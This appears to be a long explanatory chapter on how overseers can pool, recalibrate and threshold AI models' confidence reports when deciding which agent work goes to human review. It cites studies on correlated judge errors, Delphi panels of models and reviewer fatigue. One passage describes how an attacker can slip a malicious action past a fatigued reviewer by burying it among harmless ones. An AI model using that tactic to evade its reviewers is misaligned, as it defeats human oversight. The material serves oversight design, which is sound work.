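An overseer who doubts a single confidence report can collect more from further runs of the same model, from the same model with other prompts or roles, or from different models. Part of each report's error varies from one request to the next, and part is shared by all the reports. Averaging ten reports cuts the variance of the varying part to a tenth but leaves the shared part unchanged. If a model overstates its chances by 20 percentage points on average, the average of ten of its reports will also be about 20 points too high.

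### What each kind of repetition averages out

Running one model more times averages out the randomness in its sampling. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, agreement among five samples from GPT-3.5 ranked answers better than a single stated confidence. But more runs don't correct a misconception that is present in every run. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from the GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller test with ten runs per question, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong, as were 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make these error rates somewhat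 too high.

Varying the prompt averages out errors that the prompt causes. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. Fifty runs with the options in one order would not have revealed this. But a new prompt or role gives the model no new knowledge. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers the labelling of products for online shops, measured the correlation between the errors of 21 judge configurations, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The correlation averaged 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

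Combining reports from different models can also average out the peculiarities of one developer's training, but not mistakes that all the models learned from similar text or a gap in the task description they all read. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even after controlling for whether they had the same developer.

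### What a second opinion is worth

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much errors overlap among three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which response was better in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

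If two models each err with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e).

If two models each have an error rate of e = 10%, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent and 6% of the time when the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.56. So with this correlation, when the first model passes faulty work, the second catches it about 40% of the time, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

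Suppose 80% of billing fixes work, and that each reviewing model gives the wrong verdict on 10% of working fixes and 10% of faulty ones. A faulty fix costs $1,000 and a human review costs $20, as before.

| Evidence for the fix | Chance that it works | Expected loss if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One approval | 97.3% | $27 |
| Two approvals, independent errors | 99.7% | $3 |
| Two approvals, error correlation 0.56 | 98.3% | $17 |

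The second approval changes the decision from review to accept in both cases, but with correlated errors the margin is only $3. The calculation assumes the correlation is the same for working and faulty fixes. It also uses a figure from comparisons of written responses, and errors in code review could overlap more or less.

For larger panels, researchers often convert the average correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

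n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Averaging three judges with a correlation of 0.56 reduces the variance of an estimate as much as averaging 1.4 independent judges would. Adding more judges like them can't raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Hossain and colleagues point out that the formula behind these figures doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another.

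| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product-labelling judges (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

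When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The shortfall is probably smaller on clearer tasks, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed strongly on a third of the items. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. Still, the fact that some items were hard for all the models explained only a small part of the correlation between their errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the models' combined accuracy and that of independent judges.

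In tests by Hossain and colleagues, small open models made rather different errors from the leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones on these questions, so including the small models' votes did less to lower the panel's accuracy.

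Models from different developers do not necessarily make independent errors. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as the three Gemini models did, although *SynthAVE* and Kim and colleagues both found more overlap within a family or company than between them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict shared errors. They compressed 38 models' replies to open-ended questions in pairs, since two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. After a correction for character frequencies, the model pairs whose replies shared the fewest patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs whose replies shared the most. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The compression measure only weakly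 predicts shared errors for any particular pair, with a rank correlation of about −0.2. An overseer who has a few hundred past tasks with known outcomes can instead count how often two models failed on the same ones.

### Pooling rules

The simplest way to pool the reports is to average them. Another is to average their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. Extremising multiplies the pooled log-odds by a number greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 0.5. For three reports of 0.70, the average log-odds are 0.847. Doubling them gives 1.69, or a probability of about 0.845.

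| Reports | Average | Average of log-odds | Log-odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.845 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The choice of rule can determine whether work goes to review. With the second set of reports, a billing fix would go to review under either average, but after extremising it would narrowly pass the 98% threshold. Averaging log-odds also gives extreme reports much more influence. A single report of 100% has infinite log-odds and overrides all the others, which is a serious drawback with models that often report exactly 100%, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. An overseer who averages log-odds should recalibrate or cap the reports first.

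Extremising makes sense when each report rests on different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. An expert who has seen it land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If two experts saw the same toss, the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different tosses that both came up heads, the right forecast is 3/4, but averaging their reports would still give 2/3 because an average doesn't add up their separate evidence.

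*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes the correction as a push away from the prior, which is the probability before anyone looked at the evidence. For an overseer, the prior is the usual success rate on such tasks, and it is seldom 50%. Suppose 80% of fixes normally work, and three reviewers with entirely separate evidence each give this one a 70% chance. Each reviewer's evidence is a reason for doubt and multiplies the odds of success by 0.58. Applying all three reductions to the prior odds of 4 to 1 leaves a 44% chance of success. Doubling the log-odds of the reviewers' 70% estimate would have wrongly raised it to 84.5%.

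According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), human forecasts from widely different sources need a lot of extremising, and those from close collaborators need little. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) adds that teams of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, often need almost none, because they are well informed and share what they know. Language models that review the same code see the same evidence and have learned from much the same text, so they resemble close collaborators. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that as forecasters share more information, the best correction shrinks and more often pulls the average back towards the middle.

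Extremising has given mixed results in experiments with models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system that combines several runs of a language model to predict world events, multiplied its log-odds by √3, which would turn 0.70 into 0.81. It then beat a superforecaster baseline, even when that baseline was extremised by its own optimal amount. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same multiplier to another ensemble's average forecasts, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Several runs of one model provide little independent evidence, so *AIA Forecaster*'s gain probably came from correcting a tendency to hedge towards 50%. Models that judge finished work are usually overconfident instead. Doubling the log-odds would make this worse for the coding agents of Kaddour and colleagues, turning a report of 73% into 88%. An overseer should therefore recalibrate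 each model's reports, average them, and extremise only if past outcomes show that the averages are too cautious.

### Cooke's Classical Model

Both kinds of average give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's protocol, the Classical Model, instead weights experts by their answers to seed questions. As Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, experts usually give three values for each unknown quantity, such as the number of infections in a province. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first value, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These values define four ranges, and if an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to the seed questions should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

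The first score, statistical accuracy, compares these expected proportions pⱼ with the observed ones sⱼ. With q seed questions, the discrepancy is

2q × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ).

Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a discrepancy at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which treats the seed questions as independent. If an expert answers ten questions and the truth falls in the four ranges one, four, four and one times, the expert scores 0.83. An expert whose ranges are too narrow, with counts of three, two, two and three, scores 0.002.

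The second score, informativeness, measures how far an expert's values concentrate the probability compared with spreading it evenly over all plausible answers. It stops experts from earning a high weight with ranges so wide that they are useless. Each expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × informativeness,

and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight at all. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

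The Classical Model's advantage over equal weights is much less clear when it is tested on questions that were not used to set the weights. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues) reports that the model beat equal weights in 76 of 78 studies, but those comparisons used the same seed questions that had produced the weights, which favours the weighted version. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a 2008 study by Robert Clemen in which the weighted distributions were more informative than equally weighted ones but less well calibrated, and a 2009 study by Lin and Cheng in which the two performed similarly. In the paper's own test, three neurologists answered ten seed questions, and the researchers predicted each answer with weights from the other nine. Performance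 weights nearly halved the squared error of the best estimates, from 26.6 to 14.7, but improved the logarithmic score of the whole distributions only from 37.3 to 36.3, and three experts are too few to settle the matter.

Equal weights are hard to beat because they need no estimating. Errors in a varied group partly cancel, while performance weights add an error of their own if they rest on little data. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who criticize performance weighting, argue that ten seed questions can't show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. No human expert would answer that many questions, but a model could in an afternoon, so the objection has much less force for models if the overseer can find enough suitable questions. Hanea and Nane advise that seed questions should come from the same field as the real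 questions and have exactly the same format, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. For example, a model's record on trivia is a poor basis for weighting its reports on software fixes.

### Weighting language models by seed questions

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted the idea to models that give a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question. They call their method Cooke weighting, but it doesn't use Cooke's formula. They average each model's logarithmic score over the seed questions in a subject, and make the model's weight proportional to the exponential of that average. This single score rewards accuracy, calibration and informativeness, and no model's weight falls to zero.

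Suppose three models have average log scores of −0.10, −0.30 and −1.20. Exponentiating these scores gives 0.90, 0.74 and 0.30, the geometric mean probabilities that the models gave to the right answers. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15. If the models put the chance that a fix will work at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.99, the weighted average is 0.70 and the plain average is 0.76. The weighted average is lower because the most confident report came from the model with the worst record. An overseer with a threshold of 0.75 would accept the fix using the plain average but review it using the weighted one.

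These weights only mildly favor models with better scores. A model with an average score of −0.10 gets only 1.2 times the weight of one with −0.30, whether the scores come from ten questions or a thousand. In Cooke's formula, by contrast, the same degree of miscalibration reduces an expert's weight more as the number of seed questions grows. Zheng and Zhang's formula multiplies the scores by a factor that they normally set to 1, but an overseer with plenty of data could raise it.

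They tested the method on two public question sets, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, using a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds. One panel contained Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. A mixed panel added four other models, including GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows how often the option with the highest pooled probability was right.

| Panel and questions | Best single model | Equal weights | Seed-question weights |
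|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, MMLU | 93.8% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 87.8% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 93.5% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 88.0% | 83.8% | 87.8% |

Weighting beat equal weights by 0.2 to 2 points with three strong models and by 2 to 4 points with the mixed panel. Most of the mixed panel's gain came from discounting the weaker models, since the weighted panel of seven was no more accurate than Claude alone on MMLU-Pro. An overseer with good seed questions could use them to pick the best model and avoid paying for the other six.

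Weighting helped most when the panel included unreliable members. In one test, Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics to the three real models. On economics questions, equal weights gave 67.4% accuracy, a single weight per expert for all subjects gave 84.7%, and separate weights for each subject gave 88.9%. Real models' failures rarely divide so clearly by subject, so this test shows what the method can do in favourable conditions. Separate weights also need more data. On the mixed panel, with five seed questions per subject, separate weights gave 85.9% accuracy and a single weight per model gave 86.5%. With fifty seed questions per subject, separate weights gave 87.4% and a single weight gave 86.8%.

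### Letting the experts discuss

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, replaces the weighting formula with a meeting. The experts first make private judgements, then compare them and discuss their reasons. A facilitator asks them to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. In the neurologists' study, Williams and colleagues found that SHELF beat both weighting methods on two of three scores. But Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that strong personalities can dominate a group, members can hide their real views, and the group as a whole can be overconfident.

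The Delphi method avoids some of these problems by keeping the experts apart. They answer privately and give reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over further rounds. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) simulated the process with language models. Five copies of one model played different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another copy wrote the summaries.

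To check accuracy, the researchers mainly had the simulated experts predict how often various AI agents had succeeded on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the experts, the average prediction was off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when the other agents' average was used as the prediction. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the predictions became little better than noise. These tests used a single round without discussion, so they don't show whether the Delphi process improved the estimates. The experts' stated ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the task set.

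Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts, this time with two rounds. In one, on how much AI would help someone write malware, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. In another, on melting ice sheets, both models' median forecasts for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human figure. Agreement with people is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because nobody yet knows the right answers.

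In a study of ransomware risk, giving one model different roles added little diversity. Its first-round estimates differed by 2.4 points on average between roles, while different models in the same role differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between the two models was still 4.4. Human experts in a Delphi study also move towards one another, but they may bring separate knowledge to the discussion, which copies of one model mostly can't. Close agreement among copies after a discussion is therefore poor evidence that their estimate is right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the disagreement between different models.

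## Turning confidence into a rule for human review

An overseer can't apply the accept-or-review rule directly to a stated confidence, whether it comes from one report or several, because the rule's threshold applies to the real chance of success. An overseer with a record of past work can correct the stated confidence first. The rule then has to allow for gaps in that record and for the limits of the human reviewers.

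### Recalibrating on past outcomes

Suppose the overseer has a few hundred finished fixes, each with the confidence c that the agent stated and a note of whether the fix worked. A common correction is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

logit(p) = a + b · logit(c),

where logit(c) is ln(c/(1 − c)) and p is the corrected chance of success. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the values of a and b that fit the record best. The intercept a moves every estimate up or down, and a slope b below 1 makes extreme estimates less extreme. Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is zero.

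A badly overconfident agent might have a = −1.5 and b = 0.6. When it states 95%, the log-odds are 2.94. Multiplying by 0.6 and subtracting 1.5 gives 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 57%.

| Stated confidence | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected chance of success | 18% | 34% | 45% | 57% | 78% |

At the billing threshold of 98%, the overseer accepts none of this agent's fixes without review, since the agent would have to state about 99.99% confidence for a fix to pass. Reviewing them all is right because accepting even a fix stated at 99% has an expected loss of $220, while a review costs $20. If a failure cost only as much as four reviews, the threshold would be 75% and fixes stated at 99% would pass. A stated 100% needs separate treatment because its log-odds are infinite, so the formula would leave it at 100%. Treating it as 99.5% before the correction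 gives a corrected confidence of 84%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as stated confidence rises, and it fits a staircase instead of a smooth curve. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Platt scaling, a logistic correction much like the one above, on small neural networks that predicted rain and loan repayment. For rain, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.038, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.008. For loans, Platt scaling cut it from 0.064 to 0.025, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.006. But the study had more than 14,000 past cases for validation in each domain. With a few hundred, the two-number formula is safer, because the top step of the staircase decides what the overseer accepts and may rest on only a handful of fixes.

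A correction that suits one kind of work can be wrong for another. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. They fitted a temperature for each of three kinds of judgement, using a few dozen labelled cases each time. On new cases, the correction improved the logarithmic score for one kind and worsened it for the other two. The fitted temperatures ranged from 0.65, which would turn a stated 95% on a two-option verdict into 99%, to 4.45, which would turn it into 66%. An overseer should therefore fit each kind of work separately and check the result on cases not used in the fit.

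### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

As long as b is positive, the correction keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. If the agent states 95% confidence in two fixes, both are corrected to 57%, even if one is sound and the other is broken. The overseer can use the corrected confidence to choose a threshold for review, but still has to rely on the agent's ordering of the tasks.

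If that order is poor, b is close to zero and every corrected figure is near the overall success rate. The rule then either accepts everything or sends everything to human review. Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents were close to this.

Additional information can change the order. If the overseer fits a separate intercept for each type of task, a help-page fix stated at 90% may rank above a payments fix stated at 95%, because the agent has done better on help pages. Within each type, the order still follows the agent's stated confidence.

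### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A corrected probability is only an estimate. An overseer may want a firmer promise, such as 90% confidence that no more than 15% of the accepted work is wrong. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, describe a way to get one, which Jung, Brahman and Choi published in 2025 for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer:

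1. Collect labelled cases, each with the model's confidence and a note of whether its answer was right.
2. Start with a very high cut-off, and count the cases above it and the errors among them.
3. Find the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 10% of the time.
4. If this upper bound is below the limit, lower the cut-off and repeat. Stop at the first cut-off that fails, and use the last one that passed.

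The bound depends heavily on the number of cases. With 20 errors among 200 cases, it is about 13%, so the cut-off passes. With four errors among 40 cases, the observed error rate is the same, but the bound is 19% and the cut-off fails.

High stakes require much more data. To show with the same 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%, the overseer needs at least 114 cases above the cut-off with no failures. Even an agent whose accepted work fails only 1% of the time would meet that requirement only about one time in three.

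The guarantee limits only the average failure rate of the accepted work, so it can allow individual pieces that the cost rule would send to review. Suppose the overseer accepts 100 billing fixes, of which 90 have a 0.5% chance of failure and ten have a 15% chance. The average chance of failure is 1.95%, which satisfies a 2% limit, but each of the ten doubtful fixes has an expected loss of $150 and should have gone to review. A guaranteed threshold is therefore a useful check on the accepted work as a whole, but it can't replace the cost-based threshold for each piece.

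### How often the thresholds kept their promise

Jin and colleagues compared this method with a naive rule that took GPT-4's confidence at face value. The target was 85% agreement with human judgement among accepted cases, so the naive rule accepted every verdict with at least 85% confidence. The statistical method used 500 labelled cases and passed doubtful cases along a chain of three models. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 random splits of the data.

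The researchers tried the statistical method with several confidence signals. One averages a model's probabilities over prompts that imitate different human annotators. Another comes from a small network they trained to rank correct verdicts above incorrect ones. The table shows how often the accepted verdicts met the target.

| Data | Naive rule | Tested cut-off, imitated annotators | Tested cut-off, trained network |
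|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 0% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (conversation) | 36.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 31.8% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless replies) | 0% | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The naive rule nearly always accepted too many cases. The tested cut-offs did far better but accepted fewer cases. With the trained network, they accepted between 37% and 56%, compared with 71% to 88% for the naive rule. They were supposed to succeed in 90% of splits but missed that target on two of the four datasets. When the chain began with a weaker model, even the cut-offs using the trained network missed it on all four.

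The method assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Random splits ensure this, so a change in the cases can't explain these results. Jin and colleagues blame another assumption, that the risk of error falls as confidence rises. On HH-RLHF, the stated confidence of one small judge had an AUROC of only 0.52. In theory, though, stopping at the first failed cut-off keeps the guarantee valid even when risk falls unevenly, although the method then accepts less work. A shortfall this large therefore probably has other causes too. One may be the chaining of models, since each later model receives only cases on which earlier models had low confidence, and these may differ from the cases used to set its cut-off.

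The link between confidence and risk also weakens when a model has many options. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, had models pick the text that people liked best from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. They compared pairs of confidence cut-offs and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, this share rose from 14% with five candidates to 34% with 20. A share of about 50% would mean no relationship between confidence and risk. An agent that chooses among many possible fixes for a bug could have the same problem.

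Their remedy splits the choice into two stages. The model first produces a shortlist long enough to contain the option humans prefer with a guaranteed probability. It then picks from the shortlist if its preference is clear enough, and otherwise declines. In both stages, the share of reversed pairs stayed at or below 8%. But the guaranteed probabilities multiply, so 90% at each stage gives only 81% overall, and 98% overall would require about 99% at each. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist does not become less reliable as the model's preference becomes clearer.

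A threshold can fail badly when future cases differ from the labelled ones. Li, Miao and colleagues used JEV's confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to pass to a stronger model. They chose thresholds on 96 labelled pairs of texts, of which only 32 came from a difficult set that tests reasoning, mathematics and code. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, the chosen threshold did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pairs but reduced it by 4.8 percentage points on the difficult ones.

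A more cautious rule requires a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss, rather than the measured loss, to be at most two points. With about 100 local labels, this cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. Choosing a separate cut-off for each kind of work reduced it to under 1%. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, the combination matched the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, here the stronger model, but only by passing 74% of the pairs on.

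For some tasks, no confidence cut-off helps. When JEV judged general answers without reference text, its average confidence was 91%, but it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time and its AUROC was 0.498, about chance level. It also made more errors when the worse answer was more elaborate. Among its verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong on these pairs, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

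### The success rate of agent and reviewer together

A threshold on accepted work leaves out what happens to the rest. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluated the combination of agent and reviewer on 750 audits of patient records. In each case an agent answered a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. The rule escalated every audit below a cut-off to a clinician. If s is the share of audits accepted, A the success rate among them and H the success rate of the reviewed ones, the overall success rate is

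R = sA + (1 − s)H.

No clinicians took part, so the researchers assumed that H was 90%. Of the 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But showing an overall success rate of at least 76% required review of 29.6% of Sonnet 5's audits and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60. By the formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted audits were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's, even though Sonnet 5 had fewer audits reviewed.

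The researchers chose each cut-off on half of the cases and checked it on the other half. A rule passed if a cautious lower estimate of its success rate on the second half reached the target. Only 46% of the rules passed when the researchers aimed exactly at the target, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points above it. A rule could have a good average success rate and still fail. For example, GLM-5.2's rule sent only 10.9% of its audits to human review and had an overall success rate of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower estimate was 72.5%.

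Some models reported so few distinct confidence values that their rules sent more audits to human review than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and the only rule that met the target sent every audit to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better. Yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of its audits, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable cut-off overshot the target.

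The reviewer also limits what any rule can achieve. If H is 90% and no agent's accepted work is right more often than that, the overall rate cannot exceed 90%. If an overseer wants 98% overall and has an agent whose accepted work is right 99.5% of the time, at most about 16% of the work can go to a reviewer who succeeds 90% of the time. An overseer should measure the reviewer's success rate on escalated work, which is usually harder than average, before relying on more review to raise the overall rate.

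### A reviewer with limited attention

Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors as the queue grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who approves or blocks a coding agent's actions, such as deleting files or deploying software. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity C. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this simulation to 125 actions that a language model had scored for risk, most of them chosen to be hard to classify.

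| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two thirds. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data from real people, so the percentages should not be applied to an actual review team. The mechanism is still plausible, and a simple example shows what it depends on. Suppose 100 fixes arrive in a day, 20 of them faulty, and the reviewer follows Turan's curve with a capacity of 25.

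| What the reviewer sees | Faulty fixes seen | Faulty fixes caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, in order of arrival | 20 | 11.1 |
| The 40 with the lowest confidence | 14 | 13.2 |
| 40 chosen by uninformative confidence | 8 | 7.5 |
| All 100, starting with the same 40 low-confidence fixes | 20 | 15.0 |

Reviewing 40 fixes catches more faults than reviewing 100, but only if confidence ranks the fixes reasonably well. The last row shows that reviewing more does harm when sound work tires the reviewer before the faulty work arrives. If the work can wait, the overseer should put the riskiest items first. When failures differ in cost, the overseer should rank items by expected loss, (1 − p)L, which requires calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking. A payments fix with a 3% chance of a $1,000 failure should come before a help-page edit with a 30% chance of a $50 one.

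If the work can't wait, fatigue raises the cost of each review. Suppose the reviewer has just reached capacity and 30 more reviews will follow, each with a 5% chance of a $1,000 failure. One extra review lowers the chance of catching each later failure by two percentage points, which adds $30 of expected loss. This raises the cost of the review from $20 to $50, so the confidence threshold falls from 98% to about 95%.

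An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a rule that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A rule that escalated 26% stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions, beyond which it failed too.

### How people respond to a displayed confidence

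Software can apply the threshold without showing anyone a confidence score. But reviewers may see the agent's confidence in the work they check, and many users have no rule, so they decide for themselves what to accept.

People can learn to correct for a misleading signal if they get enough feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour of dot in a brief animation. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each of 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

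| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model this learning with the same log-odds line that recalibration uses, but each person's intercept and slope shift a little after every answer. At the start, participants typically treated a stated 50% as about 65%. They learned to discount overstated confidence almost as well as they learned the standard signal. With the reversed signal, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

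In the experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, its confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and feedback was immediate. Reviewers at work rarely have such good conditions. A reviewer who learns of one failure a month, weeks after the decision, could take years to learn what participants learned in 50 rounds. Software can fit the correction using all reviewers' cases at once, and refit it when the model changes.

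Recalibrating a model's stated confidence may not change what people do with it. Nizri and colleagues showed people either the original or the recalibrated probabilities of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. They ran a similar experiment on approving loans. Recalibration made almost no difference to people's trust or to the correlation between the displayed probabilities and their decisions. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because correlation mostly measures whether decisions follow the order of the probabilities, which recalibration barely changes.

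Decisions followed the probabilities more closely when the researchers also exaggerated the displayed figures to offset people's tendency to underweight high probabilities. In the formula they used, a stated 98% feels like about 92%. An overseer should be wary of this remedy because the displayed figure is no longer the true probability. Showing the recommended action alongside the true probability is better.

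Confident wording influences people much as numbers do. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard geography question and said whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. On average, they said they would rely on strongly worded answers 65% of the time, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. They relied even more on plain statements that didn't express certainty, so removing the confident words would not make people more careful.

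In a separate test, GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded English answers and 15% of its Japanese ones. Multiplying these error rates by the reliance rates gives about a 7% chance in English and a 12% chance in Japanese that someone relies on a wrong answer. GPT-4o is an old model, and relying on answers that are right 85% of the time can be reasonable, depending on how much harm an error would do compared with the effort of looking the answer up.

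Explanations can also make people too trusting. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence helped people judge how accurate the answers were and tell right ones from wrong ones.

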